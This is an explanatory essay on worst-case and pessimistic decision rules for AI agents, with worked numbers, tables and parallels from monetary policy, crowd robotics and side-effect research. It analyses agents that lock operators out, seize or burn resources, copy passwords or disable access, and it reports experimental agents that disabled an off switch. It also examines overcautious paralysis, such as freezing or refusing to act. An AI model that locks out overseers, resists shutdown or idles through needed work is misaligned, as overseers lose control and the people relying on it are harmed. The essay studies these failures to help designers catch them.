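The fuel example has x₀ = x₁ = 0.3, so acting normally is the better choice once the ordinary hypothesis has a weight of 0.3. The agent would burn the fuel only if it were more than 70% confident in the threat. A pure maximin agent with the same two hypotheses burns the fuel even if it gives the threat a weight of one in a million, because the worst case is 0.3 if it burns the fuel and 0 if it acts normally.

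This is a big improvement, but it gives less protection against precautions that lose the agent little value. When a precaution has the same value in both worlds, the agent acts normally only if the weight on the ordinary hypothesis is at least that value. The vault requires a weight of 0.6. A seizure worth 0.99 in both worlds requires 0.99, so a 2% suspicion would be enough to trigger the seizure. These values are also the agent's own, and as the lockout example showed, they can leave out most of the harm to people.

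The author expected the agent's actual strategy to be something like acting normally and starting to burn energy if things seemed to be going badly. In that case the prior only postpones the drastic act. Suppose the agent initially gives the ordinary world a weight of 0.9 and the threat a weight of 0.1, and an alarm is nine times as likely if the threat is real. After one alarm the weights are equal, and the agent keeps its fuel. After a second, the threat's weight is 0.9, and the agent burns the fuel. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often alarms are false and whether one fault could set off both.

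The author also considered hypotheses in which the agent is doomed unless it performs a particular sequence of actions. An agent with only hypotheses like these would perform the actions required by the one with the highest weight, much as AIXI would. In practice, some of these hypotheses would require opposite actions. A weight of 0.015 on "protect the fuel or lose everything" would cancel most of a weight of 0.02 on "burn the fuel or lose everything", leaving a small incentive to burn it. The strength and direction of that incentive depend on how the designer set the prior.

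### Meteors and tearful goodbyes

Another commenter questioned how often a hypothesis drops out. In their example, someone is playing a betting game while a meteor might be about to come through the ceiling. Some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, keep a little value even if the meteor is coming. A player who follows maximin and has Knightian uncertainty about the meteor will therefore spend much of their time on goodbyes instead of the game.

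The author agreed that this was right for full Knightian uncertainty. The answer changes if the player puts ordinary probabilities on two hypotheses, one in which almost anything could happen and one in which the meteor almost certainly won't come. Suppose a day of playing is worth 0.8 normally and 0 if the meteor comes, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.2 normally and 0.05 if it comes. With a 5% weight on the meteor, playing has an expected value of 0.76 and goodbyes about 0.19. The meteor still affects the decision if the player can respond to it without giving up much. A quick call to their parents that lowers the value of a normal day by 0.001 and raises the value of a meteor day by 0.04 would be worth making.

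The phone call is harmless, but an AI agent might lose just as little by copying a password or disabling another system's access. The prior removes reactions to unlikely threats only when the agent would lose a lot by them, so reactions that lose it almost nothing remain.

### What bounded values add

So far the worst possible value has been 0. Suppose the feared loss is −1,000 instead, while burning the fuel is still worth 0.3 in both worlds. Acting normally now wins only if

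ζ₁ − 1,000ζ₀ ≥ 0.3

With weights that add up to 1, the threat must have a weight below about 0.0007.

| Value of keeping the fuel under the threat | Pure maximin | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burns the fuel | Burns it if the threat's weight exceeds 0.7 |
| −1,000 | Burns the fuel | Burns it if the threat's weight exceeds about 0.0007 |

Diffractor and Vanessa assume that utility is bounded and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling alone doesn't solve the problem. If you rescale a range of −1,000 to 1 this way, burning the fuel is worth about 0.9993, and the agent still burns it once the threat's weight exceeds 0.0007. A bound helps only if the designer doesn't let one feared disaster take up nearly the whole scale.

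With values between 0 and 1, a precaution can save at most 1 under the threat. If it loses c in the ordinary world, the threat's probability must exceed c/(1 + c) before the agent takes the precaution. This minimum is about 41% for a loss of 0.7 and about 0.1% for a loss of 0.001. Without a bound on values there is no minimum, because someone can always imagine a threat large enough to justify the precaution despite a tiny probability. A pure maximin agent ignores probabilities, so a bound doesn't help it. The agent therefore needs both a prior, so that the threat's probability affects its choice, and a bound, so that the size of the threat can't overwhelm that probability.

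Someone has to choose the prior, and Aryal and colleagues tested what happens when that choice is badly wrong. Their agents chose repeatedly between two arms of a gambling machine, one paying out 30% of the time and the other 70%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm also had a chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The standard agents assigned a probability to their world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was safe or risky.

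When 99% of worlds were risky, a standard agent that believed only 1% were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of 609.6. The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, and a standard agent with the correct prior did exactly as well. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a standard agent with the correct prior. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so 39.6 is the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times.

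The results are a good argument for pessimism when you don't trust your prior. But the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap by refusing to pull an arm, and the experiment gave it nothing to seize or destroy. It also had Knightian uncertainty about whether there was a threat, which is the condition under which the entropy-bomb objection holds. If the agent could have wrecked the machine for a steady reward of 0.35 per turn, it would have preferred that under its worst-case rule to the 0.3 it could expect from the worse arm.

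### Evidence from interest rates

Economists have studied a similar question in monetary policy. From the late 1990s, several of them used worst-case methods from control engineering to ask whether a central bank that fears its model is wrong should react more strongly or less strongly to bad news.

The older answer was "less strongly". Barlevy sets out the model behind it, which William Brainard published in 1967. A central bank wants to cancel a disturbance x using a policy r, such as a change in interest rates. The policy's strength is k on average, with variance σ². If the bank wants to minimise the expected square of its miss, it should choose

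r = x / (k + σ²/k)

With x = 1, k = 1 and a variance of 0.25, the response is 0.8, compared with 1 if the bank knew the strength exactly. A response of 1 would hit the target on average, but its uncertain effect would make the expected squared miss 0.25. A response of 0.8 reduces this to 0.20, with 0.04 from undershooting on average and 0.16 from the uncertain effect.

This result was very influential. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, quotes Alan Blinder's recollection that it was "never far from my mind" when he was vice chair of the Federal Reserve.

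Early worst-case studies mostly found that a policymaker guarding against the worst case should react more aggressively than one who was sure of the model. Thomas Sargent in 1999 and Marc Giannoni in 2002 both reached this conclusion, and Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, reached it in most of the cases they examined.

Onatski and Stock used a two-equation model of the US economy and a simple rule that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap (how far output is above or below its normal level). The table shows how much the rule changes the interest rate, in percentage points, when inflation or the output gap rises by one point.

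| What the policymaker guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| No model error | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Model errors and shocks, first worst-case measure | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Model errors and shocks, second worst-case measure | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Broad model errors only | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The large responses come from the cases that combine model errors with shocks. Onatski and Stock were wary of these cases because a bad enough pattern of shocks can produce the worst case without any model error. They preferred the formulation in the last row, which allows very general model errors and leads to a smaller increase. When they restricted the errors to fixed changes in the model's equations, the response to inflation fell below its level with no model error.

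Their intuitive explanation was that the worst case for a policymaker is an economy that is unstable when left alone and barely responds to interest rates. A strong response limits the damage in that case, but makes the economy more volatile if the original model was about right. Noisy data would normally make a policymaker respond more cautiously, but adding moderate measurement error to the model reduced the largest inflation response only from about 6.4 to between 5.8 and 6.2.

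### Why the direction varies

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, argues that the aggressive results come from the models these economists chose, not from the worst-case rule itself. One way to check is to apply the rule to Brainard's problem. Suppose the policy's strength is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, so its average is still 1 and its variance is still 0.25. Brainard's formula gives a response of 0.8. A worst-case policymaker chooses 1, because the squared miss is then 0.25 at either strength, whereas a response of 0.8 gives a squared miss of 0.36 if the strength is 0.5.

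In this case, planning for the worst removes the caution that averaging would have produced. But if the policy might backfire, planning for the worst means not intervening at all, as in Barlevy's earlier example. The 2010 paper suggests picturing an evil agent who controls the policy's strength. If the range of possible strengths includes zero, the agent can always make the policy useless, so intervening can't improve the worst case, and if the range also includes negative strengths, intervening can make it worse.

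Barlevy also gives a simplified version of Sargent's problem, in which planning for the worst case leads to a stronger response. Each period's disturbance is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new random shock. The policymaker must respond before seeing the current disturbance, and does so by offsetting a fixed share a of the previous one. If the policymaker knows that ρ is 0.6, the best a is also 0.6.

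Now suppose the policymaker knows only that ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Leaving aside the fresh shocks, which nobody can offset in time, the average loss each period is proportional to

(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

The denominator shrinks as ρ approaches 1, because a persistent disturbance builds up and increases the loss from every mistake. If a is 0.6, the loss is 0.10 when ρ is 0.3 and 0.47 when ρ is 0.9. The worst-case policymaker raises a to about 0.71, where the two losses are equal at about 0.19. The uncertainty makes the response stronger even though the range of ρ is symmetric around 0.6.

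A policymaker who minimises the expected loss would respond similarly. If every value of ρ between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely, the best response is about 0.67. If only the two extremes are possible, and equally likely, it is 0.80, which is stronger than the worst-case response. This supports Barlevy's view that the result comes from the asymmetry in the losses.

The word "aggressive" can also be ambiguous, because a policy can be aggressive about one goal and relaxed about another. In Barlevy's version of Giannoni's model, the central bank wants to keep both inflation and output on target but doesn't know how much output it must give up to bring inflation down. In the worst case it must give up a lot, so the bank keeps output closer to target and lets inflation drift further.

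Jefferson, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, similarly concluded in the 2024 speech that the best response to uncertainty depends on the context, and that policymakers should sometimes act quickly and sometimes cautiously. When inflation might be persistent, averaging and worst-case methods both tend to favour a stronger response.

The table gathers the main cases, including the fuel store.

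| What might be true | What a worst-case planner tends to do |
|---|---|
| The policy might backfire | Hold back or do nothing |
| The policy might be much weaker than expected, but can't backfire | Respond more strongly |
| The problem might persist and build up | Respond more strongly |
| The problem might grow out of control while the policy barely works | Respond much more strongly |
| An enemy could do more harm with a resource than anyone could do good | Seize or destroy the resource |

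In each case the planner moves towards whatever leaves it least exposed to what it doesn't know. Sometimes that means waiting, but the rule doesn't favour waiting in general. The evidence from economics is limited because a central bank can reverse an interest rate decision and, in these models, can't confiscate anything. Still, the models show that worst-case planning can produce strong reactions even when the model contains no enemy.

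### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can check a design by listing the acts that would shrink an adversary's options and comparing each act's worst-case value with that of ordinary operation. The best place to start is the bad worlds in the agent's set. For each one, the reviewer can identify what the harm depends on, such as fuel, computing power, access to the controls or another agent's freedom to act. The reviewer can then list the ways the agent could take, destroy or block each of these, along with any milder way to reduce the same risk.

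The table does this for the pump controller, using only the ordinary and saboteur worlds. The values for operating and locking out are the same as before, and the other two acts are new.

| Act | Ordinary day | Saboteur | Change in worst case | Saboteur weight needed for the average to favour it over operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate normally | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Require two people to confirm each command | 0.85 | 0.4 | +0.3 | 14% |
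| Lock everyone out | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 43% |
| Burn the reserve fuel | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 75% |

A positive number in the fourth column is a warning. All three precautions beat normal operation in the worst case, and a maximin agent would choose the lockout. An agent that averages does better, and giving it a mild precaution can make a drastic one less attractive. With the two-person rule available, it would need to be about 71% sure of a saboteur before it preferred the lockout, compared with 43% without the rule.

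The reviewer should then ask whether the values include the harm to other people. Suppose the designers deduct 0.25 in both worlds for losing the ability to correct the system. The lockout's worst value then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the maximin agent switches to the two-person rule. But if the designers had never offered that rule, the agent would burn the fuel instead. Penalising only the drastic act that somebody noticed may therefore lead the agent to choose another drastic act.

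Any list of acts will be incomplete, so it also helps to test the effect of resources directly, by recalculating the worst-case value of normal operation in a world that starts with half as much fuel. In the first example of this section, that value rises from 0 to 0.15. An agent whose worst case improves when the city has less fuel has a motive to get rid of fuel, even if nobody has yet thought of a way it could do so.

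Cohen and Hutter's theorem on precedent can counter that motive for unprecedented acts, but only if β is high enough. The reviewer should therefore repeat the comparison at the β the designers plan to use, and again with the beliefs the agent would hold after one alarm and after several.

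## Checking for harmful inaction

An agent can pass a check for drastic precautions because it does almost nothing. Pessimism can paralyse an agent in two ways. It may judge that every action could plausibly lead to disaster, and so reject every plan. Or it may stick to one familiar option and never gather the evidence that would show it a better one.

### A bad story for every action

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen returns to an adversary that looks for a bleak world-model that fits past data. If the adversary can find a plausible account of how every action ends badly, the agent can't act. Cohen's example of an account worth ruling out is that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Designers could rule out such accounts by penalising complicated models, or by making the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions.

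Experience also limits these stories, but only gradually. Suppose the adversary may use any model that makes the past data at least 1/100 as likely as the best model does, and the best model treats Tuesday ferries as perfectly safe. After n safe trips, the highest risk of disaster per trip that the adversary can still propose is

p = 1 − 100^(−1/n)

The proposed risk of disaster is 78% after three safe trips, 21% after 20 and 4.5% after 100. If a safe trip is worth 0.9, a disaster 0 and staying at home 0.5, the agent will board once the proposed risk is below 44%, so somebody else has to make eight safe trips first.

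### A fear the agent never tests

Suppose an agent can choose between a known option with an average reward of 0.5 per step and an unknown option whose average reward could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and is actually 0.8. A maximin agent compares 0.5 with the worst case, 0.3, and takes the known option. Doing so gives it no information about the unknown option, so it makes the same choice at every step. After 1,000 steps, its expected total reward is (0.8 − 0.5) × 1,000 = 300 lower than if it had always taken the unknown option.

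An agent that maximised expected value and thought every average in the range equally likely would value the unknown option at 0.6 and try it immediately. If the true average had been 0.3, 17 trials would have lost the agent only 3.4.

Demonstrations can free the pessimist. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the true average of rewards between 0 and 1:

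observed average − √(ln 20 / 2n)

where n is the number of demonstrations. If the observed average is 0.8, the bound passes 0.5 once n is greater than ln 20 / (2 × 0.3²), or 16.6. So it takes about 17 demonstrations. The observed average will vary, though. If the option pays 1 on 80% of tries and nothing on the rest, 17 demonstrations have only a 55% chance of lifting the bound above 0.5. For a 99.9% bound, the agent would need 39 demonstrations with an average of 0.8.

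Small improvements are much harder to establish. If the unknown option's average reward were 0.55, the agent would need about 600 demonstrations to prefer it at 95% confidence, and ignoring it for 1,000 steps would lose only 50 units of reward.

Cohen and Hutter introduced their mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Suppose their agent knows that its mentor always takes the unknown option. If the agent starts with its belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 and uses the same noise as in the pump example, it will ask the mentor on about 7% of steps at first, rising to 15% as its belief settles near 0.8. Collecting 17 demonstrations would take between 110 and 260 steps. But if the mentor always took the known option too, the agent could stay at 0.5 forever and still satisfy the theorem about catching up with the mentor.

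### Overcaution in planning and learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem early. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning rule that maximises the worst possible return. Cohen and Hutter, relying on a survey by García and Fernández (2015), report that such extreme pessimism was more harmful than helpful in Chris Gaskett's 2003 experiments.

Gaskett tried a softer rule, which assumes that the agent has a fixed probability of taking the worst action instead of the best at each future step. Suppose that probability is 10%, and the worst action at any dangerous spot ends all reward. A route to a goal worth 1 then scores 0.9 if it passes one dangerous spot and about 0.35 if it passes ten. The agent prefers the safer route but doesn't treat either as hopeless.

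Many robust planning methods produce a different kind of overcaution because of how they define the worst case. They let an adversary choose the worst transition separately for each state and action, which allows the planner to work backwards one step at a time. But the combination of these worst transitions may not correspond to any possible world.

Suppose a delivery drone has 100 units of battery, and each leg of a round trip uses 60 units against the wind and 30 with it. The drone doesn't know the wind's direction, but the wind is steady, so the round trip uses 90 units either way. A planner that picks the worst wind separately for each leg assumes a headwind both ways, calculates that the trip needs 120 units and keeps the drone on the ground. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes its minimum over whole world-models, so it would make the trip if all its models had a steady wind.

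Ghosh, Atia and Wang, in *ORVIT*, use separate sets of this kind. They also deal with what they call the information deficit, which is that the worst case may lead to states the agent never visited in training. Their agent explores optimistically. It adds a bonus to the estimated worst-case value of each action, with a larger bonus for actions it has rarely tried. For one way of measuring uncertainty, the number of training steps needed grows in proportion to

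H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε²

where H is the length of an episode, σ is the size of the uncertainty set, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable shortfall. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by 32. This is a good remedy for an untested fear if the agent can restart after each mistake, as it can in this training environment. A city can't restart after a flood.

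In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try out actions during training. Most methods penalise actions that the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens without the penalty.

Ni and colleagues began with a problem much like the one above, a gambling machine with two arms. The data covered only one arm, which paid out half the time. They trained a group of models on these data, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the unseen arm as about the familiar one. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent chose the familiar arm on all 100 pulls, however good the other one was. An agent without the penalty tried the unseen arm and then committed to whichever looked better. It did slightly worse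 than the cautious agent when the unseen arm was bad and much better when that arm was good.

They then built a full system, NEUBAY, and tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robots. To isolate the effect of pessimism, they added penalties of different sizes and kept the rest of the design the same. The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

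| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL data (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL data (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The largest penalty lowered the average score in every row, but a penalty greatly helped on some tasks, raising the score on one hopping task from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty size varied by task.

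NEUBAY scored 80.1 on the first group, above the 68.9 of RAMBO, the adversarial system that Cohen thought promising, but below the best conservative method's 83.6. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour and moderate variety, and only 3 of the 15 with decent behaviour but little coverage of anything else. This fits the two-armed example. Caution does the most harm when the recorded behaviour is poor, because the data then leave out the good actions.

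Without the penalty, an agent can learn greatly inflated values for actions it has never seen. NEUBAY counters this by simulating long futures, often hundreds of steps, and stopping where its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. When Ni and colleagues lowered the level of disagreement at which it stops, scores on 16 datasets fell to nearly zero. They suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical, which seems sensible, since a simulated robot's failures only lower its score.

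### The robot that freezes in a crowd

Some robots stop moving when they meet a crowd. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls this a fundamental impediment to classical motion planning.

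Trautman and Krause concluded that robots get stuck in crowds because their planners predict people's movements as if the robot weren't there. They found that predictive uncertainty had little to do with it, and neither did the quality of the predictions for each person. Uncertainty can look like the cause because a robot that isn't sure where each pedestrian will be in three seconds has to keep clear of a large area around each of them, and in a crowd those areas soon cover the floor.

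Suppose six people are walking side by side down a corridor towards a robot. A perfect forecast of where they would go if the robot weren't there shows no gap. In practice someone would step aside to let the robot through, but its planner can predict this only if it models how people respond to the robot.

When a pessimistic agent freezes, its designers should check whether any of its world-models includes people making way. If none does, lowering β won't get the agent moving, because even the most optimistic model in the set predicts a blocked corridor. The designers have to add a model in which people make way.

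Later systems have reduced freezing but not eliminated it. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot towards movements that suit pedestrians. *HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow people who are already going its way. In tests on recorded and synthetic crowds, it froze much less than the methods it was compared with, which tended to get stuck when dense crowds came towards them. It also worked in a real crowd without retraining.

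*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge when planners put safety first. Stopping in a busy station may not keep a blind person safe. The study looks at how giving users more control might help.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It gains nothing if it refuses to choose, but experimenting may leave it with low reward permanently. A mentor who knows the right action can solve the problem by demonstrating it once.

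In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell work out how much help such an agent needs. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these payoffs. Even a 0.1% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so the total risk has to shrink, not just the average risk per step.

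To let the agent transfer what it learns, Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation lowers the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. If L were 0.1 per millimetre, applying advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray to a 3.1 mm spot would lower the safety payoff by at most 0.01.

Even with this assumption, asking the mentor too rarely can be disastrous. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and chooses at random which action is right in each, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks so rarely that it has to guess at nearly every step. About 500,000 of its guesses will be wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 4 in a million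 chance of survival, while the mentor never fails.

For a mentor whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that, over T steps, both the expected number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow roughly no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Unlike in Cohen and Hutter's comparison, the agent and the mentor each start from the beginning, so an agent that chose Hell on its first step would have to account for all the reward it missed afterwards.

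The table shows what the formula gives for the number of questions, leaving out constants and other factors, which may be large.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These figures show how the bound grows and don't predict what a real system would do. An agent that needs ten numbers to describe its situation could ask on half of its first million steps and still satisfy the theorem. The paper acknowledges that when n is large, the bounds are only just better than asking every time, and suggests that starting with recorded data could reduce the questions considerably. The measure of closeness must also be perfect, which amounts to a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows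 how to build one.

The mentor in these models answers within the same step. If a real mentor takes an hour to answer, the agent has to do something during that hour, and the theorems don't cover what it does.

### Whether paralysis is a graceful failure

Cohen argues in *Safety cases for Pessimism* that if pessimism hampers an agent too much, "this would be a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one." The agent that loses 300 by sticking to its known option fits this description, because it does its job badly but hurts nobody, and its designers have time to fix it.

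The pump controller is a harder case. Suppose it stops the pumps whenever it is unsure and calls an operator, who takes two hours to arrive. The water can rise 40 cm before it enters people's homes. In dry weather it rises 1 cm an hour, so the operator finds it 2 cm higher and restarts the pumps. In a storm it rises 25 cm an hour and reaches the homes after 96 minutes. The controller behaves identically on both days. Its failure is graceful only if

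rate of harm × time until help arrives < margin before the harm is permanent

With a two-hour wait, that means the water must rise by less than 20 cm an hour. An operator who responded faster, a taller flood wall or a better fallback than stopping the pumps would make more of the controller's pauses harmless without changing its pessimism.

Cohen also assumes that excessive pessimism produces inaction. In the pump example, however, raising β made the agent lock everyone out before β was high enough to make it stand by. A designer who raises β slightly past the point where the agent is useful, expecting an idle agent at worst, might get a lockout instead.

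I think the claim is reasonable for a system whose work can wait, such as one that proposes designs for new materials. It shouldn't be part of the safety case for a system that already controls something dangerous.

### Signs a reviewer can measure

The reviewer can start with the query rate, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. This rate should fall as the agent gains experience in familiar conditions and rise again when conditions change. If it stays flat after many demonstrations, the agent may not be transferring what it learns, or its threshold may be too strict.

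Measuring the share of null actions, such as waiting, stopping or refusing, requires a definition of "null action" that suits the system. For example, leaving pump settings alone is not a null action if the pumps are running. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses a "Freezing Number", which counts how often a robot is stuck in a crowd for longer than a set time. It also counts close-range disruptions to people around the robot, which is sensible because a robot could avoid freezing by barging through the crowd.

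Neither measure is enough without the third, which is how much the agent loses while waiting or holding back. The table compares four invented agents over 1,000 steps, using the earlier example of an unknown option whose true reward is 0.8. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, and the mentor always takes the unknown option.

| Agent | Query rate | Null actions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the known option | 0% | 0% | 300 |
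| Does nothing | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Starts with 17 questions and gets instant answers | 1.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Starts with 17 questions and waits ten steps for each answer | 1.7% | 17% | 136 |

The agent that never tests its pessimistic prediction has a perfect record on the first two measures, so it looks busy and independent. Only the loss shows the problem, and the agent's logs can't reveal it because they contain no data on the option the agent avoided. The reviewer has to get the 0.8 another way, such as having the mentor handle a random sample of the same situations or testing the option in a simulator.

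All of these figures depend on how hard the test was. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations of robots in dense crowds don't report controlled crowd densities or test densities beyond those used in development. A robot that never froze in a half-empty hall may freeze constantly at rush hour. The equivalent test for the pumps is to simulate heavier rain than the controller has handled before and check whether it takes more null actions when the water is rising fastest.

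The reviewer should record the longest pause as well as the total downtime. A hundred one-minute pauses add up to the same downtime as one 100-minute pause. In the storm, if the pumps can clear the water between the short pauses, the city floods only during the long one.

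## Choosing the safe default

In the storm, the pump controller flooded the city because its default was to stop the pumps. If they had kept running, the two-hour wait for the operator would have done no harm. So designers have to choose the default as carefully as they choose β. When the pump controller can't decide, it could:

- do nothing, which leaves the pumps at their last setting
- stop, which switches them off
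- return to an earlier state, such as yesterday's settings
- hand over to a human, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does with its mentor
- run a simple trusted policy, such as a float switch that turns the pumps on whenever the water passes a set level

### What each default assumes

| Default | Assumption | When it does harm | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The last command still suits the situation | Conditions change and the settings don't | Readings drift while commands stay constant |
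| Stop | The system is harmless at rest | The task needs continuous control | Damage starts or speeds up soon after the stop |
| Return to an earlier state | That state was safe, and everything since then is reversible | Effects have spread outside the system, or other people have built on them | Restored records no longer match the world |
| Hand over | A competent person can answer in time | Many agents ask at once, or the person doesn't understand the situation | Requests and waiting times grow |
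| Trusted policy | Its sensors work and the situation is within its range | Something happens that its designers never tested | The policy runs at its limit and the problem gets worse |

Doing nothing and stopping are easy to confuse. For an agent that controls a city's flood pumps, doing nothing leaves the pumps as they are, while stopping turns them off. The result is the same if the pumps are already off, but if they are running at full power when a storm arrives, stopping them floods the city and leaving them alone keeps it dry. A specification that lists "no action" as the fallback needs to define whether that includes turning off whatever is already running.

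Rolling back to an earlier state appeals to software designers because computers can restore backups, but a backup covers only what is inside the system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't take back an email it has sent or a payment it has made. Some actions inside the system are irreversible too. In tests on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the AI model GPT-5 permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake. A rollback default therefore works only if the agent saves what it needs before each risky step and refuses steps that no saved copy could reverse.

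A trusted policy should be simple enough for its designers to test across its whole range. The float switch is that simple and would handle the storm, but it would also keep pumping water into a burst main.

### Measuring an agent against a default

Research on side effects also uses defaults, but to measure how much an agent has changed the world. An agent carrying a box across a room shouldn't break a vase, but designers can't list everything it should leave alone. They can instead penalise it for changing the world, which requires choosing a baseline for comparison.

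Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this point of comparison the baseline. At each step the agent receives

task reward − λ × (deviation of the current state from the baseline state)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Their main measure of deviation, relative reachability, looks at every possible state and asks how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline. It counts only the losses and averages them. This makes breaking a hundred vases worse than breaking one, whereas a simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, treats them alike.

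The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats the dish when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

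Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means leaving the customer's sushi alone and 0 means taking it. With a relative reachability penalty and the starting-state baseline, it scored 0. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can reach a state in which it still exists. The penalty counts that as a loss regardless of who caused it, so the agent takes the sushi to stop the customer from eating it. A pump controller with the same baseline might stop engineers from removing an old pump.

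The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the dish anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In a second world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. An agent using the inaction baseline and a version of relative reachability that counts slower routes as a loss rescued the vase, collected its points and put it back on the belt to break.

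Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase is intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. If 17 steps remain after the rescue and the agent leaves the vase safe, it ends with 33 points. If it can put the vase back and let it break within four steps, it ends with 46.

Stepwise inaction compares the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. An agent that rescues a vase by moving it is penalized once for the move. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so breaking it would not reduce the penalty. Some effects are delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on a belt and it breaks two steps later. To catch these, Krakovna and colleagues simulate the future from both states, assuming the agent does nothing more.

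The table shows the results for the version of relative reachability that counts slower routes as a loss.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's dish | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |

These results also depend on the choice of measure. If the penalty covers only irreversible losses, the vase stays safe even with the inaction baseline, because taking it off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

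In another test, an off switch would stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, probably because staying on gave them more options than the baseline did, and their penalty ignored gains. Agents penalized for any change in their options left the switch alone. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty also makes it harder for an agent to change the world for the better.

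### When inaction isn't safe

Stepwise inaction passed both belt tests, but inaction causes no disaster in those worlds. Krakovna and colleagues themselves give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so the baseline at every moment is a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this problem affects any task that needs continuous control. An expert could design a safer baseline, such as following the road, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

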